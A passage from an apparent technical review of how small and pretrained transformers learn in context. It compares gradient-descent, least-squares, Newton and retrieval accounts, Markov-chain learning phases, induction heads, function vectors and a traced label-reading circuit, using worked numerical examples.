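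The glider argument also depends on the pattern arising by chance. A given arrangement of 250 cells has only a 1 in 2²⁵⁰ chance of appearing at a particular place in a random grid, but a person can put it there deliberately. Attackers can likewise construct unlikely prompts. Even if the description of a learner is short and correct, a search over ordinary contexts might never find the one that makes the learner behave unexpectedly.

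## Which learning procedures do small transformers implement, and is there only one?

Linear regression is a convenient task for studying a transformer's learning procedure because statisticians have several well-understood methods for it. In 2022, two teams used tasks like those of Garg and colleagues to argue that small transformers run textbook learning algorithms within the forward pass. Later experiments have challenged that claim, and studies of other tasks have found that one training set-up can produce several procedures.

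### One attention layer, one gradient step

The simplest proposal is gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of linear attention can carry out one step of it. In this set-up, each token holds a whole example, (xᵢ, yᵢ), except the last, which holds the query with a zero in place of the answer, (x, 0).

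At the token that receives information, an attention head computes a vector to search with. At each token that supplies information, it computes a vector to match against and a vector of content to pass on. With suitable weights, the layer then works as follows:

1. The search and match vectors keep only the inputs, so example i gets the score xᵢ·x.
2. The content vector keeps only the label, yᵢ.
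3. The layer multiplies each label by its score, adds up the results and multiplies the total by −η, where η is a step size stored in the weights.
4. It adds this number to the label slot of the query token.

The slot now holds −η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). The output stage reverses the sign, giving the weighted sum of labels from the earlier number example. This sum equals the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights.

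The layer also updates the label slots of the examples. Each label yᵢ becomes the error that remains after the step, so a second layer with the same weights takes another gradient step. For context B, the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), a step size of 0.05 and the query 3 give:

| Layers applied | Label slots of the examples | Implied slope | Answer to query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
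| 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining error. The layers change the data, so no activation holds the slope.

This shows only that such weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on problems with ten dimensions and ten examples, then compared it with the hand-built layer on 10,000 new problems. The two layers gave almost the same answers and responded almost identically to changes in the query. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones closely enough that a layer using the average of the two sets had the same loss. On inputs drawn from a wider range than in training, the trained layer's error rose just as gradient descent's did.

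For this small network, the evidence concerns the weights as well as the answers. But a single linear attention layer can do little else with a regression problem, so we can't assume larger networks work the same way. Deeper networks in the same study did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched GD++, a variant that multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ between steps, where X is the matrix of example inputs and γ is a tuned constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so a single step size works better across all directions.

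Matching a five-layer network required tuning a step size and a γ for every layer, ten numbers in total. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and hand-built weights now increased the loss. The agreement was also weaker with standard attention and normalisation.

In text, an input and its label are in separate tokens. When the researchers separated them this way, a two-layer network learned to match one gradient step, not two. Just before its error fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that this layer joins each input to its label and the second performs the gradient step. The researchers conjecture that language models learn in a similar way, but their experiments don't test this.

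### Matching deeper networks to known algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence that transformers run standard regression algorithms. One was a pair of constructions for d-dimensional inputs, both using a transformer with a fixed number of layers. The first takes a gradient step on one example and needs activations of a size proportional to d. The second updates a ridge regression solution to include one more example and needs activations of a size proportional to d². Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights, and for pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) its slope is Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ).

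On noiseless problems with eight dimensions, a 16-layer transformer's predictions agreed closely with those of least squares and much less well with those of one gradient step or of averaging the nearest examples. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched the one with the smallest weights. When the labels were noisy, ridge regression was the best match. At every noise level tested, the ridge penalty λ that best fit the transformer's predictions was the ideal value from Bayesian statistics, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights.

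The best-matching procedure also changed with depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though even that fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more came closest to least squares.

Gradient descent could produce the same sequence without any switch between algorithms if deeper networks take more steps. In the table above, the slopes after one and two gradient steps are 1 and 1.5. Ridge regression gives the same slopes for context B when λ is 10 and 10/3. Further steps approach 2, which is the least-squares slope. Akyürek and colleagues compared their networks with one gradient step on the whole context and with a single pass through the examples one at a time. They didn't include several steps on the whole context, so their results can't rule out a network that takes more steps when it has more layers.

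Their last kind of evidence came from probing a 16-layer network trained on four-dimensional problems. They could decode the sums of inputs times labels, the counterpart of Σxᵢyᵢ, from around layer 7, and the least-squares weights only from around layer 12. Either construction would compute them in this order. But the best probes were non-linear, whereas the constructions store both quantities linearly, and the researchers didn't intervene on either quantity.

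### A rival claim of Newton's method

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a faster method than gradient descent. Newton's iteration finds the inverse of a number S without dividing, by starting from a guess m and repeatedly replacing it with m(2 − Sm). With matrices in place of numbers, the same rule gives the inverse that least squares needs. For context B, S = Σxᵢ² = 10 and the slope is 20m. Starting from m = 0.05, the two methods compare as follows:

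| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Each gradient descent step halves the error, while each Newton iteration squares the relative error. Gradient descent takes eight steps to reach 1.992, and the number of steps it needs to match Newton's method doubles with each further Newton iteration.

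The 2023 study found that predictions from successive layers of a trained transformer matched successive Newton iterations, with about three iterations per middle layer. At that rate, gradient descent would need about eight times as many steps to match each extra layer. This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, because the researchers had to train a new readout for every layer to get its predictions, so they measured how good an answer each layer's activations can yield. The trained network also can't be following the construction in their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method, because that construction uses roughly one layer per iteration and the network advances about three iterations per layer.

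The two positions are more similar than their names make them seem, since GD++ also corrects for how the inputs vary. Much of the dispute comes from conflating different kinds of claim. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives constructions for ridge regression and least squares at any desired precision. If the architecture can implement all of these algorithms, a proof that it can implement one is no reason to think that a trained network implements that one.

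Comparing a network's answers with an algorithm's can rule out some algorithms, but different methods can easily give the same answer, as the two slopes of 1.5 in the table show. Showing that a network computes in the same way as an algorithm also requires matching the steps, which von Oswald and colleagues did for one layer. For the deeper networks, the evidence is mostly predictions and probes.

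Small transformers may learn more than one way to fit even a straight line. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that computes the least-squares formula directly, using layer normalisation. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, which provides the division the formula needs. The study found trained networks that mainly used this method but also had another mechanism that improved the fit further. It suggests that different types of solver may exist for the same small architecture. In a related experiment, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) fixed 50 examples and varied the query. The network's answers lay close to the least-squares line. One part of its output supplied the slope, and another corrected the constant.

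### When the prompts change

Least squares works on inputs from any distribution, provided they determine a solution, so a transformer that had learned it should work on prompts from a new distribution. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reports that transformers trained on regression fail when the prompt distribution shifts, and concludes that they aren't implementing least squares. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of whether language models can replace specialised models, draws the same conclusion from this result.

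Failure of this kind is weaker evidence against some algorithms than others. The gradient-step learner with a step size of 0.2 finds the correct slope for context A. If we triple the inputs to 3 and 6 and keep the true slope at 2, one step moves its estimate from 0 to 18. A fixed step size suits only a certain range of inputs, so gradient descent can fail outside that range even when training was perfect. This is why the layer trained by von Oswald and colleagues could fail on wider inputs and still count as gradient descent.

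A better test changes the labels and keeps the inputs the same. In both least squares and gradient descent from zero, the answer is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so tripling every label triples the answer and multiplies its squared error by nine. If the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained used either method, tripling the weight vector would have raised its error from 0.0006 to about 0.005, but the error rose to 0.03. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) applied a similar test to a 12-layer transformer trained on sets of 20 examples in five dimensions. The test changed the distribution of the labels but not the range of conditions that determines how fast gradient descent converges. The transformer's solutions broke down where gradient descent's did not, so the choice of step size can't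 explain the failure.

Poor arithmetic could explain some of the discrepancy. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error of transformers levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, even on problems with an exact solution. The networks also had trouble learning to multiply numbers precisely. A network might follow the right steps inaccurately, and its errors could grow when the numbers are unusual. Testing only the final answers can't distinguish such a network from one that uses a different algorithm.

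The failures also aren't universal. Garg and colleagues took a model trained on noiseless labels and tested it on inputs that varied more in some directions than in others, and separately on noisy labels. Its error stayed close to that of least squares in both tests, except when the labels were noisy and the number of examples was close to 20, the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single trained layer of linear attention tolerates queries from a new distribution and labels that aren't an exact linear function of the inputs, but fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes. Training the layer on several input distributions didn't fix this, though larger, non-linear transformers were more robust in their experiments.

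The range of functions used in training also affects what a network learns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on linear functions whose weight vectors came from one cap of a sphere, then tested them on the rest of the sphere. Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees performed well only on functions from the cap, while those trained on larger caps generalised to the whole sphere. With few examples, networks trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees beat least squares on functions from the cap, because they had learned which weights were likely. Least squares doesn't use that information, so these networks weren't doing least squares.

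*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that some transformers learn from prompts like those in training but fail to learn in a way that works on any distribution. The evidence supports the claim that a transformer's answers approximate those of least squares on a stated family of prompts. It doesn't support the broader claim that the transformer implements least squares, which implies that it would work on any distribution. An explanation of the learner also has to predict its failures on other prompts, because they are part of its procedure.

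### Choosing an algorithm from the context

*Transformers as Statisticians* proves that a single transformer can implement several learning algorithms and use the context to choose between them, which it calls in-context algorithm selection. The assumption so far, that a network runs only one algorithm, can therefore be wrong. In one version of this selection, the network fits each candidate to some of the examples, tests the results on the others and answers with the candidate that did best.

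Suppose a network can run both least squares and ridge regression with λ = 5. After the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), least squares gives a slope of 2 and ridge regression a slope of 1. If the third pair is (3, 6), least squares predicts its label perfectly, so the network uses least squares. If the third pair is (3, 3.5), least squares is off by 2.5 and ridge regression by only 0.5, so the network uses ridge regression. The network can do all of this in one forward pass with fixed weights.

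A researcher who tested this network only on noiseless contexts would see least squares every time. Ablating the ridge regression components would change nothing, so they would seem irrelevant. An explanation of the learned function could omit them, but an explanation of the learner would have to include both algorithms and the rule for choosing between them. The constructions prove that such a network is possible. *Transformers as Statisticians* leaves open how a trained transformer would make the choice internally.

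### Four phases of learning Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues found four phases across the two-layer networks described earlier, though no single network went through more than three. In each phase, a network either generalised to new chains or memorised the training chains, and it used the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs.

This second choice changes the prediction for the earlier sequence A B A C A B A. Four of the seven states are A, so a network that predicts from single-state frequencies gives A a probability of 4/7 as the next state, even though A never follows A. A network that uses pairs gives B a probability of 2/3, as calculated earlier.

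Gibson and colleagues compared each network's predictions during training with four ideal predictors, one for each phase. The order of the phases depended on the number of training chains:

| Training chains | Phases, in order |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Generalises from single states, memorises using single states, memorises using pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises from single states, generalises from pairs, memorises using pairs |
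| More than about 7,000 | Generalises from single states, generalises from pairs |

Networks in the middle range end up memorising because memorising gives a lower error on the training chains. The upper boundary is extrapolated from how long networks took to start memorising after they had learned to generalise. This time grew so steeply with the number of chains that it appeared to become infinite near 7,000. A separate estimate of the boundary, based on the share of chains the networks memorised, was about 5,000.

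To trace the circuits, they cut each connection by replacing the vector it carries with that vector's average. They found four circuits. In the initial phase, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and an MLP turns the average into a prediction, while the current state has almost no effect. The single-state memoriser computes the same average but combines it with the current state to retrieve a stored table of probabilities. The other two circuits use pairs and were described earlier: the matching network's induction head and the memorising network's average over encoded pairs.

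So the four phases involve only two kinds of mechanism for adapting to a particular chain. Both memorising circuits build a task state, and the swap described earlier for the pair memoriser had a similar effect in the single-state memoriser. During training, the information about the chain's identity in the pair memoriser's task state rose towards its maximum. Probes suggested that this state encodes how likely each stored chain is, rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence.

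Gibson and colleagues also intervened on training to find out what sets the boundaries. When they slowed learning of the attention that the induction head relies on, without changing the architecture or the forward pass, the lower boundary roughly doubled. Telling a later MLP which chain had produced each sequence sped up memorising and raised the boundary tenfold. Whichever circuit develops first makes the better predictions, so training strengthens it and the other circuit receives a weaker signal. The lower boundary therefore depends on which circuit develops first. A network trained on 50 chains has the capacity for an induction head but memorises before one forms.

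The upper boundary seems to come from limited storage. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that decodes the task state lowered the boundary tenfold, while adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs made little difference. This suggests that storing and retrieving many tables is harder than recognising which table applies.

In another test, the researchers forced the second attention layer to attend equally to every position, which makes an induction head impossible. When the residual stream was large enough, the same four phases still appeared across networks trained this way, including the one in which they generalise from pairs. These networks generalised using a task state. So two networks can make much the same predictions even when only one of them has an induction head.

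### A weighted mixture of two predictors

Between phases, a network's predictions can lie somewhere between two ideal predictors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that such a network behaves like a weighted average of a memorising predictor M and a generalising predictor G:

prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G.

M assumes that the context comes from one of the training tasks, while G assumes only that it comes from the broader distribution the researchers drew those tasks from. In the earlier Markov example, M gives B a probability of 0.82 and G gives it 2/3, so a network with p = 0.88 would give it about 0.80.

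The weight p depends on the number of training steps N and the number of training tasks D. Its log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β,

where ΔL is how much better M predicts the training data than G. The last term is shorthand for the extra complexity of M, with β determining how heavily complexity counts. (Each predictor's complexity is raised to the power β before the subtraction.) To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data needed to run each predictor and took the smallest file size. M has to include every training task, so its file grows with D.

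Early in training, N is small and the complexity penalty favours G. As evidence accumulates, M's better fit outweighs the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. More tasks make the penalty larger, so the change comes later. The account is called rational because it treats the network's behaviour as a sensible trade-off between fit and simplicity, given how fast networks learn and their bias towards simple solutions.

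The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted for each setting to checkpoints from 11 training runs. They tested it on linear regression, classification and predicting the colour of balls drawn from an urn. On regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the network's predictions (R² = 0.97). Agreement on classification averaged 0.92, and the rank correlation for the urns averaged 0.97. These averages cover 72 phase maps, which varied in MLP width, context length and task dimension. Wider networks behaved as if they penalised complexity less, and they memorised more.

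The formula uses only three parameters to fit many networks, and it also predicted behaviour in conditions left out of the fitting. But much of the content is in M and G, which the researchers derived in advance from how they generated the data. M contains every training task, so a complete description of the mixture is much longer than the formula for the mixture weights. The account also doesn't use the network's own weights or activations, so it could be equally accurate for a network with two separate circuits and for one with a single circuit that gives intermediate answers.

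A further difficulty is that slowing one circuit's learning moved the lower boundary in experiments by Gibson and colleagues, even though it changes neither the complexity of the two predictors nor how well each fits the data. The formula has no separate term for how quickly a circuit forms. Refitting its constants might match the new boundary, but it wouldn't explain why the boundary moved. The lower boundary also involves predictors based on single states, which the two-predictor account doesn't include, though Wurgaft and colleagues expect they could add these without much trouble.

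### What "the learner" refers to

Every network has exactly one learner, the map from contexts to learned functions, but it may implement that map with more than one procedure. A network trained on far more than 7,000 chains appears to end up using one procedure, the induction head. A network built for algorithm selection has several procedures and a rule for choosing between them, so its learner includes that rule.

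The mixture of Wurgaft and colleagues also differs because its weights depend on training and not on the context, so p is the same for every prompt once training stops. M contains a mixture whose weights do depend on the context, since it weights each stored task by how well that task fits the examples. We can count M as one procedure, in which the context changes only the quantities it works with, or count each stored task as a procedure and M as a selector among them. The number of procedures therefore depends on how finely we divide the computation, and an explanation should specify the parts and the rule that combines them instead of just naming an algorithm.

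A fixed mixture and a selector would behave differently on new tasks. Suppose a network's memorising predictor, M, is limited to the two chains in the earlier example, and we give the network a long sequence from a new chain in which B and C are equally likely after A. M will usually end up near 0.9 or 0.1 for B, while G approaches 0.5. If M is near 0.9, a fixed mixture with p = 0.88 will stay near 0.85 however long the sequence gets. A selector could give M less weight when it predicts badly, and so move towards 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their account to sequences from the training tasks, where M and G usually both predict well. They describe extending it to new tasks as an important next step.

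## How much of the learner has been explained in pretrained language models?

Researchers who train small transformers on regression or Markov chains choose the task family and know which algorithms to compare the network with. Researchers studying language models trained on text have neither advantage. Most studies of these models have therefore started with one component, such as one kind of attention head, and tried to determine how much of in-context learning it accounts for.

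### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that induction heads, which Gibson and colleagues also found in their matching network, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. After A B … A, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. This works for any A and B, so the head isn't retrieving memorised phrases.

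Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which the models gained most of their ability to learn in context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gain shifted too. Ablating the heads in small models removed much of the ability. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

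Later work added causal evidence for pretrained models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else was also learning from the sequence. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

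How much these results explain depends on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measure it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That covers any use of earlier text, including the repetition of a name, so a head can account for much of it without explaining how a model infers a rule. In the animal prompt, for example, the last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows were followed by "vump" twice and "plerk" twice, so literal induction doesn't favor either label. The model needs a head that treats "herring" as similar to "trout" and "salmon". Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads also do this fuzzier matching, and they found some that do. But their hypothesis doesn't specify which similarity the heads use or how the information that a trout is a fish gets to the position of its label. Induction heads supply one step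 of a learner, looking up what followed something earlier in the context.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Another approach looks for a compact record of the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted one from a small number of attention heads. Atkinson and Harsha (2024), in *In-context Learning*, describe the method, which has three steps:

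1. For each attention head h, average its output over many prompts for the same task t, such as giving a word's opposite. Call the average ā_h(t).
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replace one head's output at a time with its average, and measure how far this restores the right answer. Select the set A of heads with the largest effects over all tasks.
3. Add up the selected averages to get the function vector, v_t = Σ ā_h(t), where the sum runs over the heads in A.

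Adding v_t to the residual stream at a suitable layer makes the model do the task when the prompt contains no examples, and sometimes in the middle of ordinary text. The method worked in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters.

Todd and colleagues give several reasons to think that a function vector does more than push the output towards certain words. Function vectors work for opposites, but a fixed shift that turned "hot" into "cold" would move "cold" further from "hot" instead of back to it. Vectors that favoured the same output words also had different effects. Adding a function vector at a late layer has almost no effect, which suggests that intermediate layers carry out the task. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vectors are references to functions.

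At about the same time, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used the model's whole activation at the last arrow and called it a task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a formal test for these vectors. The researcher extracts the vector without showing the model the test query, then inserts it into a prompt that contains only that query. The vector is successful if the model does nearly as well as it would with the examples, and better than it would with neither the examples nor the vector.

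These experiments are good evidence that pretrained models can have a task state. They cover how the model selects a learned function, but not how it builds the state from the examples or how later layers turn the state into an answer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reported that it was still poorly understood how task vectors emerge and encode the task, and conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

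Averaging over prompts also limits what a function vector can reveal. Every prompt about opposites specifies the same function, so the average loses little. But if half of the prompts paired fish with "vump" and the other half with "plerk", the average would mix the two pairings, which the model has to get from the context. The method is therefore better suited to tasks that a model learned in pretraining and only has to identify from the prompt.

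### Did anyone show that language models do gradient descent?

A different idea, popular in 2022 and 2023, was that language models learn from a prompt by running gradient descent on their activations. If so, they would be a real example of mesa-optimization. Much of the support came from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, in which von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks that learned to take gradient steps on regression problems. The title doesn't mention regression, and some readers took the result as a finding about GPT.

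The results of von Oswald and colleagues are weak evidence that pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent. Their networks were trained specifically to fit functions to examples, whereas a language model is trained only to predict text. Even for their networks, the evidence was much weaker beyond a single layer of linear attention. The prompts also pose different problems. A regression prompt contains all the data the network needs. But suppose a prompt lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and ends with a question about the capital of Germany. The model can already produce "Berlin" from what it learned in pretraining, and the examples mainly indicate that it should answer the question instead of, say, continuing with more questions. Anyone claiming that gradient descent solves this problem would have to specify which quantity the model adjusts and which error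 the adjustment reduces.

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) made the claim about language models directly. It rewrote attention as a starting weight matrix plus a contribution from the examples, which it called a meta-gradient. As with the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, writing a computation this way doesn't show that the model runs gradient descent. The paper also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples, but it limited fine-tuning to some of the attention weights and to one step per example, in prompt order. Several of the similarities it lists therefore follow from the set-up.

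The changes caused by the examples resembled those from fine-tuning more than they resembled random changes, a result that did not follow from the set-up. But two changes that improve performance on the same task may resemble each other however they came about. The attention patterns also differed noticeably, with a similarity of at most 0.687 on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

### A circuit for labelling sentences

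In the preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) trace a learner in pretrained models from the examples to the answer. The model sees up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". The labels might separate complaints from compliments, or sentences about animals from sentences about food. The last line has a new sentence and no label. Gao and Gao study three base models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

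They found the same basic procedure in all three:

1. **Storing the examples.** About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds both the label and the class.
2. **Classifying the query.** Other heads represent the class of the new sentence at the final arrow. In Qwen, two heads do much of this.
3. **Reading.** About ninety heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match.
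4. **Gating.** A signal that some label has appeared more than once makes the readers attend to the labels. Without it, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
5. **Countering recency.** About two dozen heads, called brakes, push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

In the animal prompt, this procedure would store "fish" at each "vump" and "bird" at each "plerk", represent "herring" as a fish, and copy "vump". The readers are in effect induction heads that match on a class instead of a token, which literal induction does not do.

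To test the first and third steps, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that were identical except in one place. At each position, an attention head matches against a vector called the key and passes on content called the value. If the account is right, the class should affect the answer through the keys and the label through the values. They measured the answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

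| Difference between the paired prompts (Qwen) | Whole effect on the margin | Effect through the keys of eight readers | Effect through the values of eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels are exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| A sentence of the other class replaces one example's sentence | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The two experiments used different sets of prompts, so the rows shouldn't be compared, but within each row the main effect runs through the predicted vector. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. Gao and Gao also point out that in any transformer, even an untrained one, copying the keys and values at the label positions in every layer reproduces the whole effect of exchanging the labels, because the prompts differ nowhere else, so only the partial copies are informative.

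Gao and Gao call this procedure retrieval and found no step that resembled a gradient update. Its prediction can still match that of gradient descent. If we code fish and "vump" as 1 and bird and "plerk" as −1, then multiplying each label by the match between its class and the query's class, and adding up the results, gives the prediction after one gradient step from zero. But the readers don't compute an error or revise an estimate, and describing the procedure as gradient descent would leave out the gate and the brakes. Calling it a lookup is more informative, at least for this task.

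### How the gate works

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so a head with nothing to read must still attend to some token. In that case, these reader heads attend to the first token of the prompt. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and later heads combine their output into one direction in the residual stream at the final arrow. Adding this direction to a prompt in which no label repeats made three readers shift their attention away from the first token, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. Ablating the sixteen heads moved the signal along this direction about halfway to its value for prompts without repeats, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half of the signal comes from.

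The connection from the gate to the readers is also only partly explained. In a further test, adding the direction raised the margin on prompts without repeats by 0.58 nats. When Gao and Gao removed the direction only from what twenty readers used to search for labels, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats. Most of the effect therefore takes other routes or reaches other readers.

The gate's strength also varies between models. When no label repeated, Llama still produced a label for 67% of prompts and Qwen for only 10%. Ablating the repeat-detecting heads moved the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but it had the expected effect on the answers only in Qwen.

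Experiments on small networks trained from scratch suggest why the gate might exist. When retrieval also worked on prompts without repeats, the networks learned to store and read labels but developed no gate. Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that the correct answer on those prompts was a random new label. Four of five networks learned this task, and all four developed a gate. This result concerns the learner's causal history, and it suggests that training on ordinary text taught the pretrained models not to rely on a label that had appeared only once.

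### Removing heads and keeping heads

Gao and Gao used one set of prompts to choose 20 readers in Qwen, then ablated them on a new set. The margin fell by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The drop is large, since they report an average margin of 0.68 nats for the intact model on prompts with 12 examples. Ablating the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

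No single reader was necessary, since ablating any one had an effect of at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited output of each head, because none directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Limited output can't be the whole explanation, though. When they removed seventeen of the twenty readers and amplified the other three fourfold, they recovered only part of the loss, so the removed heads must have carried information that the three lacked.

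Ablation shows that the named heads matter. To test whether they are enough, Gao and Gao kept those heads at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt that used the same two labels. The original set had 67 heads, and a search for others that mattered brought it to 79. A later search on prompts with meaningful labels brought it to 189, about a sixth of Qwen's 1,152 heads.

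| Heads kept at the final arrow (Qwen) | Average margin with "foo" and "bar" | Average margin with rarer labels |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 identified heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 identified heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| A random set about as large as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. By this test, the heads keep 59% for the rarer labels but only 49% for "foo" and "bar". When Gao and Gao replaced the other heads' outputs with averages instead, the 79 heads kept 77% for the rarer labels and 60% for "foo" and "bar".

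With 189 heads, the margin is more than twice the intact model's. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The test does support sufficiency, because the model can favour the right label without the remaining heads' contribution at the final arrow. But an explanation of a model's behaviour should predict the margin the model actually has, so the excess is not evidence that the circuit is complete.

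The larger set matches the intact model less closely. The 189 heads miss the intact margins by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, while the 79 heads miss them by 0.28 and 0.47. The margin rises because many of the omitted heads normally lower it, and their combined effect is larger than the intact model's whole margin. These heads are therefore part of the mechanism by the standard of causal completeness set out earlier. Someone who used the 189-head circuit to predict when Qwen would give a wrong label would expect too few errors. Even a circuit that matched the average margin exactly could miss the margins on individual prompts, since those errors can cancel.

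The results also depend on what replaces the omitted heads. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text, their circuit did no better than random heads or no heads. In an early version of the test, the replacement outputs came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of invented labels, so they still carried information about the correct classes. This error put the 79-head circuit 0.49 nats above the intact model for "foo" and "bar", and correcting it put the circuit 0.28 nats below.

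### What the circuit explains

The replacement happens only at the final arrow, so every earlier position runs normally and the labels and classes are already in place when the test begins. The test therefore concerns the learned function, meaning how the model uses what it has stored. Evidence for how the model stores it comes from the paired prompts, which show what the label positions hold and in which layers the class arrives, but less about which heads put it there. Ablating six of the heads thought to write the class did no more damage than ablating six random ones.

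Even so, this is an explanation of a learner. The same procedure applies to different sentences, classes and label pairs, and Gao and Gao tested their sets of heads on prompts they hadn't used to choose them. For a given context, the learned function is also easy to describe: find the class of the query and return the label stored with that class. But each new example adds another position, so the stored labels and classes aren't a compact task state. Gao and Gao compare the two query-classifying heads to function vectors, but the heads' output changes with the query, whereas a function vector has to work for any query.

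For a single run, they split the margin into direct contributions from every head and MLP layer, and the total matched the model's margin to within about 0.05 nats. The match is guaranteed because the residual stream is a sum. The split identifies the parts that contributed directly to the answer, most of them in the last six layers, but it wouldn't reveal the procedure on its own because those parts mainly pass on information the readers collected.

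The procedure also limits what the model can learn from a prompt. Qwen never learned labels that depended on certain features, such as a word's third letter or rules about digits, and Gao and Gao couldn't find a linear representation of these features at the final arrow. When they wrote the class into the label positions and the query, accuracy on one such task rose from 50% to 71%. So the learner can connect a new label to a class that the model already represents, but it doesn't seem able to construct the class from the examples.

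### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention each reader pays to the matching labels. In a slightly simplified form, their formula is

m = rn / (rn + (N − n) + k),

where m is the share of attention on matching labels, N is the number of examples, and n is the number whose class matches the query. The constant r is how strongly the head weights a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and k covers everything else in the prompt, including the first token. The formula follows from how attention works if r and k stay the same for a given head. Whether they do is an empirical question.

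An invented reader with r = 3 and k = 24 illustrates the predictions:

| Examples | Matching examples | Predicted attention on matching labels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 18 / (18 + 6 + 24) = 0.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 / (3 + 1 + 24) = 0.11 |
| 18 | 9 | 27 / (27 + 9 + 24) = 0.45 |

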